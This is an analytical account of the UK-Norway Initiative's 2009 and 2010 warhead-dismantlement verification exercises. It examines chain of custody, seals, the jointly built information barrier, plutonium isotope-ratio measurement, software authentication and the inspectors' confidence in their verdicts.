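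On one occasion the inspectors found that someone had disturbed some of the seals. Footage from the surveillance camera proved that an employee who knew nothing about the exercise had pulled on a door. Cliff and colleagues present this as a success for the second layer of protection, which the British had insisted on in December. But the camera and its footage were imaginary, so the incident cannot show that a real camera would have had the door in view, or that the host would have handed over the recording unedited.

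The inspectors also criticised themselves for rushing to finish the work instead of studying the area before starting. Floor plans were not enough for this because they do not show a room in three dimensions. The inspectors also wanted a proper assessment of how a host might cheat, how likely each method was and how much protection each check would give. Without one, they had no good way to decide where more sealing or sweeping would be most useful.

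### Cheating that nobody tried

All these failures were accidents. The planners had left deliberate cheating out of the exercise and, according to NORSAR, told both teams to treat the process as collaborative. The inspectors could therefore learn which procedures were awkward or slow, but not how often their checks would have caught a host trying to deceive them.

Cliff and colleagues describe a harder test, Field Test 34, an American exercise of 1967 in which the hosts tampered with measuring equipment so that it understated the purity of the nuclear material. The inspectors' detection rate was only 4 per cent. According to the final report, this was still enough to deter a cheat, because the risk of being caught grows with repeated cheating. If a host cheats 20 times, and each attempt independently has a 4 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors catch at least one is 1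 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

This reasoning may work for a large arsenal, where a host would have to cheat repeatedly to keep a useful number of weapons. It is much less help to inspectors following one bomb, because a host who needs to cheat only once would escape detection 96 times out of 100. The attempts may also not be independent, since inspectors who miss a trick once may well miss it again.

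The participants in the 2009 exercise identified several moments at which Torland could have diverted material or substituted a fake. They doubted that a real host would take the risk, because nobody could have predicted these opportunities and they were unlikely to recur. This reasoning is plausible for lapses by the inspectors, such as a badly placed seal. It is less convincing for the covered tools, the vehicles and the instruments, because the host chooses and prepares them before the inspectors arrive and could spend months planning how to exploit them.

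### The pressure moves to the inspectors

In December the burden had been on Torland because it had issued the invitation. By June Torland had opened its site and accepted a monitoring plan, and attention turned to whether the inspectors could carry it out. The British players told Cliff and colleagues that they felt the balance of power had reversed. Norway and the United Kingdom more cautiously describe growing pressure on the inspectors, who realised that other countries would scrutinise their actions and conclusions.

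An inspecting party can therefore lose leverage when the host agrees to its requests. If the host keeps its promises and the evidence is still weak, the inspectors can no longer blame a lack of cooperation. The fault lies with the plan they negotiated, and to declare the result inconclusive, they would have to admit that they had asked for the wrong things.

That pressure could distort a verdict in either direction. Inspectors have a reason to be cautious if they fear the embarrassment of being deceived, as the British had said in December, but also a reason to find that all went well if they have to deliver a result. The host wants a favourable result too, so that its declaration is believed and it is not unfairly accused of obstruction. Delegates at the 2011 workshop recognised that both sides have an incentive for such an inspection to succeed, since a failure would reflect badly on the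 whole process. They regarded this shared interest as helpful, and it probably does make the work easier, but it also means that neither side benefits from a doubtful verdict.

### Two favourable reports

At the end, the Luvanian team wrote an inspection report and sent it to Torland for comment. The inspectors said they had been able to use every technique they considered necessary to keep an unbroken chain of custody over the declared pit. They recorded the four passes and described Torland's cooperation as exemplary. They were highly confident that the object Torland had declared to be the Odin, and its containers, had passed through every dismantlement stage Torland had described. More measurements, and documents about the object's origin, could in future give greater reassurance that it was an Odin.

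The conclusion is carefully limited to the objects that Torland had *declared* to be the weapon, and does not cover what those objects actually were. It is still generous, given that the inspectors had seen seals peel off walls, had been unable to seal some vehicles properly, had left covered tools unchecked, and had used equipment they had not authenticated. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge "obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the hosts' security, but report that both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations.

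Torland's reply was equally warm. The hosts were satisfied that they had protected their national security and met their non-proliferation obligations at all times, and they found the inspectors' requests for additional information reasonable. They agreed that the technology needed more work before it could confirm the identity of an Odin. The claim about security and non-proliferation is hard to reconcile with the unsupervised measurements, because a host that does not know what inspectors measured cannot be sure what they learned. No real secret was at risk, since the source was cobalt.

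Cliff and colleagues, who observed the exercise, thought the inspection team could have only some confidence that the hosts had dismantled the warhead. They also thought the hosts' open and cooperative manner had contributed to the finding of high confidence.

Relations between the inspectors and their hosts had become friendlier as the work went on, which Norway and the United Kingdom say also happens in real inspections. They think this can help build trust, provided the inspectors keep their professional detachment. At the 2011 workshop, the Initiative's members also reported that a proactive host increases the inspectors' confidence.

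A host's cooperation should raise inspectors' confidence when it gives them more evidence, as when the host volunteers spare seals for testing or answers a question with a record they can check. Friendliness alone would be evidence of honesty only if dishonest hosts were likely to be less friendly, and there is little reason to expect that, since a host with something to hide has a strong motive to be charming. The inspectors in 2009 received both access and courtesy, and their report does not separate the effects of the two.

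The word "high" is also difficult to interpret. The teams had no scale for confidence, and Norway and the United Kingdom say that any international discussion of it would ideally have one. Without a scale, nobody can tell whether "some confidence" and "high confidence" reflect different views of the evidence or only different word choices. Delegates at the workshop asked how much confidence is enough but did not settle on an answer. Some also noted that a real inspection might take place in a more hostile atmosphere, in which case the 2009 verdict would be a poor guide to what inspectors would report.

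### Why custody evidence could not identify the bomb

The UK Ministry of Defence treats identifying a warhead and maintaining the chain of custody as separate tasks, to be done in that order. In June 2009 the inspectors carried out the chain-of-custody task although they had been unable to complete the identification.

Suppose Torland had kept its real Odin and put a suitable radioactive source inside a convincing casing. The inspectors would still have found the rooms clean when they swept them. The glitter would have matched, the information barrier would have given four passes, and the other containers would have contained nothing radioactive. The inspectors would then have sealed the fake core into the monitored store and written the same report. Every custody check gives the same result for the genuine weapon and a good enough fake, so better seals or more frequent tests would not help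 tell them apart. The four passes showed that the radioactive material was still there after each stage, but not what the object had been before the first test.

A more capable instrument would make such a fraud harder. Cliff and colleagues compare the 2009 barrier with the one from the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency that ran from 1996 to 2002. That system tested for the presence of nuclear material, its isotopic composition and a minimum mass, so a host would have to give up a substantial amount of weapons-grade material to pass. This would satisfy Heireng and Enger's less demanding goal of taking one weapon's worth of material out of circulation, but the 2009 barrier could confirm neither the quality of the material nor the quantity. Even with those tests, Norway and the United Kingdom expect that an information barrier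 could show only that an object is consistent with a nuclear weapon, which would also be true of a lump of suitable plutonium in a box.

To rule out the lump, inspectors would need to know more about how the material is arranged and what surrounds it. That is design information, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance covers. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore concluded that a non-nuclear-weapon state should be able to contribute to the chain of custody, but that its role in solving the initialization problem is unclear. They had never intended the exercises to solve that problem, as Reistad and colleagues had told NPT members a month before the June visit.

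The inspectors tried to fill part of the gap with documents. Torland gave them a censored short history of the Odin, with dates, signatures, a serial number and some physical measurements. They could compare the serial number and measurements with the object itself. A mismatch would have shown that something was wrong, but a match was much weaker evidence because Torland had produced both the bomb and the papers and could have made them agree. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore give such documents limited value unless measurements and other evidence support them.

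Documents are more useful when the host made them long before it had a reason to lie, or when they refer to events that outsiders could observe. A forger then has to keep a whole history consistent, and each additional record is another chance to make a mistake. Such records still aren't proof, but they are more useful than a short file prepared for the visit.

Several inspectors complained that custody had begun "too late" to establish what the object was. Cliff and colleagues suggest starting at the storage site, or even at the base where the weapon is deployed, so that inspectors can watch the armed forces separate it from its missile or aircraft and immediately seal it into a container. AWE had made a similar point in its first study in 2000, which listed "provenance", a chain of custody for warheads entering dismantlement, as a separate requirement from checks on the warheads themselves.

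Starting earlier makes it harder to pass off a dummy as a warhead, but the initialization problem remains because inspectors still have to accept that the object on the missile is a warhead. A cheating state would have to deploy the dummy among its working weapons, possibly for years, and would lose the use of that missile or aircraft in the meantime. Few governments would do this to save one warhead, particularly if they did not know which one the inspectors would choose. But inspectors would need access to operational bases, and Heireng and Enger note that states guard the locations and numbers of their nuclear weapons more closely than most other military secrets.

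Later researchers have looked for ways to build up such a history without sending inspectors to the bases. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose tracking warheads with two cryptographic tools. A commitment scheme lets a state fix a record in coded form, which it can reveal later but cannot change unnoticed. A zero-knowledge proof lets the state show that its hidden records satisfy a treaty limit without disclosing them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* also describes work on a cryptographic system for tracking individual warheads. If Torland had committed itself in this way to the Odin's serial number and movements years before inviting inspectors, it could not have rewritten the history unnoticed, but the inspectors would still have needed physical evidence that the first entry was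 true.

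## The jointly built information barrier, from cobalt to plutonium

When the inspectors at Kjeller tested the containers that supposedly held the bomb or its pit, they saw only a green light on the information barrier. Britain and Norway had designed the device together because they thought a state would have little reason to trust a green light from one it had not helped make. Høibråten told a conference in California in 2011 that such a device is worth no more than the two sides' trust in it.

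An ordinary radiation detector displays a spectrum, a graph of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. An experienced inspector can often tell from the graph that something is wrong with the reading. A coloured light doesn't provide such clues, since a green light from a perfect instrument looks the same as one from a bulb wired to a battery. Inspectors can trust the light only if they know how the box works, which is why Norway and the United Kingdom called joint design "essential" in their 2010 report.

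Either country could have built the device alone, but the other would have had good reason to reject it. Inspectors would suspect that a device built by the host showed a green light for any object, and the host would suspect that a device built by the inspectors recorded data about the warhead.

Joint design had a drawback, because the Norwegian engineers could not know what the detector would encounter in a real weapon. Norway and the United Kingdom say that the teams never discussed or used proliferative information, "either explicitly or tacitly". AWE had measured real British warheads years earlier but could not share those readings with its partners. The teams therefore designed an instrument for plutonium in general, and only the British could judge how well it would suit a British warhead.

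### What each side needs from the same box

The host needs equipment certification, which is assurance that the device is safe to use near explosives and cannot store or transmit what it measures. The inspecting party needs equipment authentication, which is assurance that the device measures the object and reports the result accurately. The UK Ministry of Defence uses "equipment authentication" for both, meaning that the two parties must approve the device as matching an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information and restricted to its agreed tasks. Distinguishing the two checks is useful because they lead the host and the inspecting party to want opposite things.

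To certify a device, the host wants to supply it, operate it and keep it afterwards, since its memory has held the full spectrum of a warhead. To authenticate it, the inspectors want to take it home, open it and test it without the host watching. Whichever side last handles the device alone can undo the other side's check. If the inspectors test a unit and then leave it with the host overnight, their test gives little assurance that a green light the next day is correct.

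Both sides therefore need a chain of custody for the instrument as well as for the warhead, and the seals and cameras that protect the instrument need checking too. Norway and the United Kingdom describe authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, as elaborate and time-consuming. The players in 2009 only pretended to do these things, but the engineers had tried to build an instrument that two suspicious parties could check in this way.

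### The 2009 prototypes

AWE built one prototype in Britain, and the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built the other in Norway to the same design. Each consisted of a germanium detector and an electronic unit. A gamma ray that strikes the germanium crystal produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. The electronic unit sorts the pulses by size to form a spectrum, and its software checks whether the spectrum fits the declared material.

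The declared material in the exercise was actually cobalt-60, which emits two strong gamma rays, at 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy). The software only had to recognise that pattern. A green light meant the declared type of material was present, while a red light could mean either that it was absent or that there was too little of it. Inspectors could not tell from the light whether a weak signal came from a small source, a distant one or one behind thick shielding.

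The unit deleted all its data as soon as it had shown the result. This protected the host but made a disputed result hard to resolve. If an honest host's bomb produced a red light, nobody could check the spectrum to find out whether a loose connection or another source in the room had caused it, so the two sides could only measure again.

Høibråten lists the other aims of the design as simplicity, robustness, portability, battery power, low cost, commercially available components and a modular layout. Several of these also make the device easier to check. Inspectors can buy a standard component and compare it with the one in the unit. Battery power avoids a connection to the building's electricity supply, which could carry a hidden signal in or out. The prototypes were simple and passive, as Persbo and Bremer-Maerli had recommended, but inspectors could not take a unit apart completely once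 the host had used it.

According to Norway and the United Kingdom, the modular design was meant to let inspectors ask the host to replace any module before a measurement and examine the components for alterations. After the measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the one that processes the data. The host has to withhold that module because it has handled the secret spectrum, but it is also the best place to hide an instruction to show green whatever the detector finds. Inspectors therefore have to establish their confidence in it before the measurement.

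Having a unit from each country also made it possible to compare their results. If the two units gave different results for the same container, at least one would be wrong. Matching results would be less informative, since a mistake in the shared design would affect both.

The teams tested the prototypes under an agreed programme in May and June 2009. The devices gave four passes in the exercise. The two countries built a second jointly agreed system in 2010, according to the UK-Norway Initiative. In May 2011 Høibråten reported that a version for plutonium was nearly complete and recommended that others review the system.

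### How gamma rays reveal the grade of plutonium

The cobalt version showed whether a material was present, while the plutonium version also had to determine whether the material was weapons-grade. Plutonium is normally a mixture of isotopes. Weapon designers prefer plutonium-239, but plutonium-240 builds up the longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor. A high ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 therefore distinguishes weapons-grade material from the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel.

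The measurement relies on each isotope's characteristic gamma-ray energies. When a plutonium nucleus decays, the new nucleus often has surplus energy, which it can release only in fixed amounts that depend on its internal structure. The detector records many gamma rays of the same energy as a narrow peak, or line, in the spectrum.

The peaks sit on a background of other radiation, made up partly of radiation from elsewhere in the room and partly of gamma rays that lost some of their energy on the way out of the object. The software fits a curve to each peak and to the background beneath it, then counts only what lies above the background. Other substances can have lines in the same part of the spectrum, including americium-241, which accumulates in plutonium as it ages. The software has to separate any overlapping peaks before it can use them.

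A larger peak suggests more of an isotope, but the size of the peak also depends on how much radiation escapes from the object. Haugstad (2012), in *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger*, a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, sets out the relationship. In slightly simplified form, it is

J = α × K × M

Here J is the rate at which the detector records gamma rays from one line, and M is the mass of the isotope. K is the fraction of the gamma rays that escape the material without being absorbed or scattered. The factor α combines the isotope's emission rate, the distance to the detector and the detector's efficiency. Inspectors can know α but not K, because K depends on the object's shape, which is secret.

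A ratio gets round the problem. If the software uses one line from each isotope and the two lines have almost the same energy, matter absorbs them almost equally. K is then the same for both and cancels out:

M₂₃₉ ÷ M₂₄₀ = (J₂₃₉ ÷ J₂₄₀) × (α₂₄₀ ÷ α₂₃₉)

The barrier can thus calculate the isotopic ratio without any information about the object's geometry. Casing and other layers around the plutonium also weaken both gamma-ray lines about equally, so they do not distort the ratio, provided that enough gamma rays get through to form measurable peaks. If the lines are far apart in energy, they penetrate these layers differently, and the software needs a correction that depends on the unknown surroundings.

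Haugstad suggests the plutonium-239 line at 652 keV and a plutonium-240 line at either 642 or 687 keV. The joint device may not use these lines, but they show how the calculation works. Haugstad's emission probabilities and the isotopes' half-lives imply that a quantity of plutonium-240 emits about seven times as many gamma rays at 642 keV as the same quantity of plutonium-239 emits at 652 keV. So if the 652 keV peak contains 1.4 times as many counts as the 642 keV peak, the material has about ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Both lines are faint, so the detector needs time to collect enough gamma rays. Only about seven in every million plutonium-239 decays produce one at 652 keV.

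To keep the exact composition secret, the barrier compares the ratio with an agreed threshold and shows only whether the plutonium passes. The two sides can choose a threshold that separates weapons-grade plutonium from other plutonium without referring to any real warhead.

Yes-or-no answers can still give away a secret if inspectors obtain enough of them. Suppose they could change the threshold and repeat the test. If the item passed at 10 and 15 but failed at 20, they could infer that the ratio was probably between 15 and 20, and a few more tests would narrow the range further. The host therefore has to make sure that nobody can change the threshold after the two sides have agreed on it.

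### Dounreay and the reference samples

In the autumn of 2012 the team took the device to a licensed nuclear facility at Dounreay in Scotland and measured plutonium samples in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European body that checks civil nuclear material. The samples had a range of isotopic ratios, and each weighed of the order of hundreds of grams. This test was much harder than the one with the cobalt source, because the software had to identify plutonium and calculate a ratio instead of recognising two strong lines.

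The team then modified the device to make its results more accurate. In 2014 the team tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised reference samples of plutonium, which covered a useful range of ratios. By 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom reported that the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. For this purpose, "weapons-grade" meant plutonium with a share of plutonium-239 above a set limit.

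The team used these measurements to estimate how often, in a laboratory, the barrier would wrongly pass or fail an object. The two countries' 2015 paper gives neither figure and emphasises that laboratory error rates are not enough. The team knew the composition of its reference samples, whereas inspectors at a dismantlement plant would have an unknown object in a closed container, possibly with other radioactive material nearby.

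The project published its algorithm in detail, which allowed others to examine it. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019), Reistad, Syed and colleagues ran their own analysis on gamma-ray data the project had collected from plutonium samples. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the algorithm fitted peaks. They also concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and studied how other radioactive sources could spoil the result.

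If an error in the background causes the software to count stray radiation as plutonium-240, it calculates too low a ratio and may fail genuine weapons-grade material. Counting the stray radiation as plutonium-239 instead makes the ratio too high, so poorer material may pass. Old contamination at a weapons plant could cause either error.

In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) then tried the algorithm on spent reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive isotopes. They analysed the same data with PC-FRAM, an established program for measuring the isotopic composition of nuclear material. The two methods agreed well, but the researchers attributed some discrepancies to the other isotopes and to the different parts of the spectrum that the programs used.

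The spent-fuel result is encouraging for the basic method, because PC-FRAM was developed separately and is unlikely to make all the same mistakes. It is weaker evidence for the complete instrument, because the researchers tested the calculation and not whether anyone could tamper with the box. The reviewers also had ties to the Initiative. Most of them worked for Norwegian institutions that had taken part in it, and Reistad had helped to organise the early exercises.

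Publishing the design also lets states that did not help to develop the device look for faults themselves. This matters because not every party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can send engineers to a design team. If a state can trust only a device it helped to make, as the argument for joint design holds, the British-Norwegian device should reassure Britain and Norway but not Egypt or Indonesia. Other states would still have to establish that the unit in front of them matched the published design.

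### What a pass is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why Norway and the United Kingdom were concerned about interpreting the results. Suppose that an object passes if its measured ratio is above a threshold of 10, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

Plutonium with a true ratio of 12 is two standard deviations above the threshold, so it fails about 2 per cent of the time. Plutonium with a true ratio of 9 is one standard deviation below it and passes about 16 per cent of the time. The inspector needs to know the chance that material which has passed is poor. That depends on how likely the host was to present poor material, as well as on the 16 per cent chance that such material passes, so the 16 per cent figure does not mean that a pass is 84 per cent certain to be correct.

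If the object must be either the declared plutonium, with a ratio of 12, or a substitute with a ratio of 9, a pass is about six times as likely with the declared plutonium (98 per cent against 16). Three inspectors who trust the host to different degrees would draw different conclusions from the same pass.

| Belief before the test that the plutonium is as declared | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
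|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 86% | 3% |
| 90% | 98% | 20% |

After a pass, the most suspicious inspector still thinks the material is probably a substitute. The most trusting inspector thinks there is a one in five chance, even after a fail, that the host is honest and the instrument was wrong. All three inspectors have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. A report that gives only the colour of the light therefore leaves out much of what determined the inspectors' conclusions.

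The parties can move the threshold, but this reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If they raise it to 11, the substitute passes about 2 per cent of the time, but the declared plutonium fails 16 per cent of the time. A more precise instrument reduces both errors. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold stays at 10, the substitute passes about 2 per cent of the time and the declared plutonium almost never fails.

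False alarms would matter a lot in a large programme. With the original numbers, an honest host who presented 40 warheads would have about a 60 per cent chance of failing at least one test. An agreement would need to set out in advance how to handle a fail, because a host who demanded a second test only after seeing a red light would look guilty, and an inspector who refused it would look unreasonable.

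Repeating the test helps if the errors are random, since the substitute would pass twice in a row only about 2.5 per cent of the time. It does not help if the cause is constant, such as a software mistake or a source behind the wall, because the second reading will be wrong in the same way. Repeated tests can also reveal secrets, so a host would want to limit their number. For example, material that passes 84 times out of 100 probably has a ratio of about 11.

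The calculation also assumes that a cheat would offer lower-grade plutonium. A dummy containing weapons-grade plutonium would pass as often as a real weapon, so even an error-free barrier would not solve the initialization problem.

### Two versions of the software

An inspector also needs to know that the software does what its programmers intended. A processor runs binary code, which people can hardly read, so programmers write in another language and use a tool to translate the program into binary. The inspector has to check both the program and the translation.

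The team wrote two versions of the analysis software, which perform the same mathematical analysis on the detector data. One is in Ada, a high-level language whose text is fairly close to ordinary mathematical and logical statements. A program called a compiler turns the Ada text into binary code. The other is in assembly code, a low-level language that closely follows the processor's own instructions and is translated by a simpler program called an assembler.

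Ada and assembly code each have a plausible advantage. Ada is easier to read, so an inspector is more likely to notice a suspicious instruction. But a compiler is a complicated program, and a corrupt one could insert instructions that appear nowhere in the Ada text. Assembly code leaves much less room for hidden instructions, because an inspector can compare it with the binary code almost line by line. However, an assembly program is harder to follow, and an inspector may understand every instruction without seeing what they do together.

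Norway and the United Kingdom write that the team wanted to learn whether one version would be easier to authenticate, but their 2015 paper does not report what it found. Having both versions would still help with testing. Engineers could run them on the same recorded spectrum, and different answers would reveal a fault in one of the programs or its translation. This test would miss any mistake in the mathematics that the two versions share.

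*Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes how formal methods could help to check this kind of software. Formal methods use mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification. A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thinks to try, so proofs are valuable when an opponent may have hidden a response to one rare signal. One approach Evans cites is SPARK, which uses a restricted form of Ada designed to make such proofs easier.

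Even with a proven program, inspectors cannot trust the instrument until they establish that the chip in the unit holds only that program and behaves normally. They can compare the chip's memory with an agreed copy before the measurement, but the host will not let them near the processing module afterwards.

### Drawing units at random

Random selection lets inspectors check equipment without either side giving up control of the unit that measures the warhead. The host supplies more units than the inspection needs. The inspectors choose some at random and remove them permanently to dismantle them. One of the remaining units measures the warhead. The host knows that no inspector has been alone with that unit, and the inspectors know that the host could not predict which units they would open.

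The British and Norwegian teams tried random selection with seals in December 2010. According to Mykkeltveit, the hosts presented seals of an agreed type before any had entered the high-security area. The inspectors picked two sets at random and kept one. The UK-Norway Initiative judged that this partly compensated for the host supplying the equipment. Random selection would cost more with information barriers, because each one needs a germanium detector, but cheap electronics and interchangeable modules would reduce the expense.

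The value of random selection depends on how many units are supplied, rigged and inspected. In a hypothetical case, the host supplies ten units, two of them rigged, and the inspectors draw five to dismantle. Of the 252 ways to choose five units from ten, 56 include neither rigged unit. The inspectors therefore have about a 22 per cent chance of missing both and about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one.

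The host also needs a rigged unit to end up next to the warhead. If the inspectors choose that unit at random from the five remaining, the chance that the fraud escapes detection and a rigged unit makes the measurement is only about 9 per cent. Rigging a single unit is slightly better for the host, with a 10 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of discovery. But if the host chooses which remaining unit to use, its chance of success with one rigged unit rises to 50 per cent. An agreement should therefore leave both choices to the inspectors.

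This assumes that dismantling a rigged unit reveals the fraud. If the inspectors recognise a rigged unit only half the time, their chance of catching the host in the ten-unit example falls from 78 to about 44 per cent. A very well hidden alteration could even be in all ten units, leaving the inspectors no unaltered unit from the host for comparison. Joint design is most useful here, because engineers who helped design the circuit know what every part is for and have their own reference unit.

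Random selection also has to be the last step before use. If the host can work on the remaining units overnight, the selection shows only their condition the day before. Seals and joint custody have to protect the units between selection and use, and the inspectors must make the random choice themselves, using a method the host cannot predict or influence.

### Mass, the detector connection and practical use

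Unlike the Trilateral Initiative's device, the plutonium version did not test mass. A small piece of weapons-grade plutonium has the same isotopic ratio as a whole warhead core, so it could pass if the detector received a strong enough signal.

Mykkeltveit points out that a barrier cannot apply a mass threshold unless the host gives some indication of mass, and Torland had given none. This is a fair explanation for the exercise, but two governments could agree on a minimum mass that reveals little about any particular warhead. The team had listed a mass test as a future development, and the device still lacked one in 2015.

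A mass test is also physically difficult. Plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays so strongly that those reaching the detector come mostly from near the surface, and the layers around a warhead's core absorb many more. The ratio can still be measured because both lines weaken together, but an estimate of mass becomes unreliable. Haugstad concluded that gamma-ray measurements could give a realistic estimate only with the core removed from everything around it. Adding a neutron measurement would give a precise mass, but could also reveal the dimensions of a spherical core. An information barrier with a mass test would therefore have to process data that could reveal part of the weapon's design, and the host would have to certify the barrier even more strictly.

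The connection between the detector and the electronic unit is another weak point, because it carries the raw signal before the barrier can hide anything. Someone could tap it to record the spectrum that the device is meant to protect, or feed false pulses into it to produce a green light with no plutonium present, even if the software and every chip in the unit were genuine. The 2015 paper describes the detector as external and does not mention any protection for the connection.

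In general, the designers answer that an information barrier consists of procedures as well as hardware. The UK Ministry of Defence expected engineering, jointly controlled procedures, or both to protect the data. After the 2010 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the rules of managed access must cover equipment at every stage from deployment to retrieval. In practice, both sides could inspect the connection, seal it and watch it during the measurement. That would probably deter crude tampering, but it would again depend on seals and human observers, which had shown their own weaknesses in 2009. The inspectors would also have to authenticate the detector, since it could generate false pulses internally.

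The larger limitation is that the device remained a research tool. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom stressed that they used it to study how to build and maintain joint confidence in equipment, and that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. Reistad, in *Disarmament Verification*, likewise says the project aimed to understand how two parties can build and keep trust in an instrument through joint design of the hardware and software.

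That is a reasonable defence, but the aim had changed. In March 2010 the Ministry of Defence described the project as developing a tool to verify that an object matched the host's declaration. Five years later the two countries acknowledged that they had begun by looking for specific technical solutions and had since learned how much any solution depends on the treaty and the site. A detector that works well in one building may be useless in another where safety rules limit how close it can get to the warhead or how long it can stay there. The threats that authentication has to address also depend on who supplies the equipment, who operates it and where it is kept overnight.

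The two countries concluded that partners should write a full specification together before they build. It should cover which data the device collects, how it analyses them, every part of the hardware and software, and the conditions of use from manufacture onwards. Such a specification requires a treaty with known terms and a host willing to describe its buildings, and the Norwegian engineers had neither. The two countries also noted that research on authenticating hardware and software need not involve weapon secrets, so states without nuclear weapons can do it equally well.

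## The 2010 exercise at a British weapons establishment and the study of trust that followed

Eighteen months after the inspection at Kjeller, Britain and Norway swapped roles. In December 2010 a Norwegian team playing inspectors from Luvania visited an AWE site in Britain, where British weapons specialists and defence officials played the hosts from Torland. The planners reused the treaty, the Odin bomb and the paperwork, but warned the players that the exercise would run differently.

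The 2010 exercise was meant to show how an inspection would work under the guards, searches and safety rules of a real weapons establishment. It was therefore narrower than the June 2009 exercise, consisting only of a preparatory visit, like the one in December 2008, to a single building where a bomb in its container would arrive at the start of an inspection. The teams negotiated on the first day, visited the building on the second, and stepped out of their roles to review the exercise on the third.

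According to the UK-Norway Initiative, the Norwegians had already inspected for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, worked in national nuclear safeguards (the checks that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons) or played the hosts at Kjeller.

### Treaty duties when the host has real secrets

Norway played the host in the earlier exercises partly because it had no warhead secrets to reveal. In 2010 the hosts deciding what to withhold from the inspectors did know such secrets, so the planners needed another way to keep both countries within the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance with making nuclear weapons.

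They relied mainly on the choice of building, which stood in a low-security area of the AWE site and had no part in dismantling British warheads. Its layout and equipment therefore could not reveal how Britain takes a weapon apart. AWE's security and facility staff surrounded it with mock checkpoints that imitated many of the methods a typical weapons complex might use to control visitors. The joint planning team of British and Norwegian experts was satisfied that this arrangement met Articles I and II.

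The building solved only part of the problem, because a British specialist's refusals could still hint at which facts about a warhead matter. The inspectors saw only a closed container, so most of their questions concerned buildings, vehicles and guards, which probably reduced this risk. The hosts' frequent refusals probably helped too, because each refusal reveals less when a host withholds most details.

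### A host that only reacts

According to Mykkeltveit, the planners told the British to put security first, respond to requests without volunteering anything, and behave like people with no experience of inspections. The planners expected more confrontation than in 2008 and 2009, and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. They would consider the exercise a success if it fully explored how security affects an inspection.

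The Norwegians arrived with draft procedures, a structure for their report and a health and safety plan. They expected a detailed briefing, access to every relevant area, and building plans to trace the routes someone might use to remove material. They also wanted to confirm the site's position by satellite navigation and to learn how the bomb would travel.

The hosts welcomed the paperwork but refused most other requests. They would not release maps or plans because they considered the layout of the buildings part of the site's defences. They allowed nobody, including their own staff, to take satellite readings on the site. They gave no information about transport vehicles or timetables, and would not let the inspectors watch the bomb being moved.

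The inspectors then learned that they had prepared for the wrong kind of building. They thought it was a long-term store, but the hosts had set it aside for inspections and would bring a bomb there from a store whose location and design they refused to disclose. The paperwork had never properly defined the building's function. This arrangement also weakened the evidence that inspectors could hope to collect. After the 2009 exercise, Cliff and colleagues had suggested that inspectors start following a warhead at its storage site or earlier, but the hosts ruled this out by hiding both the store and the journey from it.

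With radiation measurements in mind, the inspectors also asked to see all ten Odins so that they could check the number Torland had declared. They asked to measure the background radiation in the building, and to know the container's dimensions and construction so that they could place a detector properly. The hosts would add nothing to their declaration about the bomb's design. They considered the container part of the weapon's physical protection, and feared that background readings might reveal what went on in the building. They proposed leaving these questions to the two countries' joint work on technology.

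### Seventy-five minutes

Citing the building's explosives and radiation safety rules, the hosts limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors. They offered two visits so that everyone could go in. They also wanted the limit for security, because a small group on a short visit is easier to control. In 2008 the players had worried that a host might use safety rules as a pretext. In this case the safety reason was genuine, but an inspector could not have told how much of the limit was due to safety and how much to security.

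On the second day, the groups went to the building one at a time while the others waited elsewhere. Each group had the same kinds of checks, searches and escorts as at Kjeller, but in more layers, and changed into protective clothing. The hosts had mentioned few of these measures the day before, and the amount of security surprised the inspectors.

The two sides had agreed on 75 minutes in the "facility" without agreeing on what the word meant. The inspectors had understood it to mean the room with the container. The hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed clothes, so changing used up a significant part of the inspectors' time on each visit.

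Inside, the inspectors had to keep to marked walkways, away from the walls and the container. The hosts let only one inspector approach the container, to check the seals that Torland's staff had applied. The hosts kept the inspectors' notepads at the exit and gave them photocopies of whatever the hosts' security staff had cleared.

The inspectors secured random selection of the seals, and later destroyed the set they kept while analysing it. The hosts carried the other set to the container in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to watch all the way. At some points both sides lost sight of the seals, so a dishonest host could have swapped them and defeated the purpose of the random selection. The escorts also found the sealing difficult to manage, and participants described the procedure as awkward.

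### From missing facts to a missing plan

A preparatory visit is meant to produce a plan for the inspection, and each restriction made it harder to write one. The inspectors had no drawings and had to stay on the walkways, so they could not explore the room or look into adjoining areas. As a result, they could not identify the routes by which a host might divert material. At Kjeller the inspectors had swept the rooms, sealed the doors and checked everything that crossed the boundary. The Norwegians could not plan the same measures here because they did not know the building's boundary.

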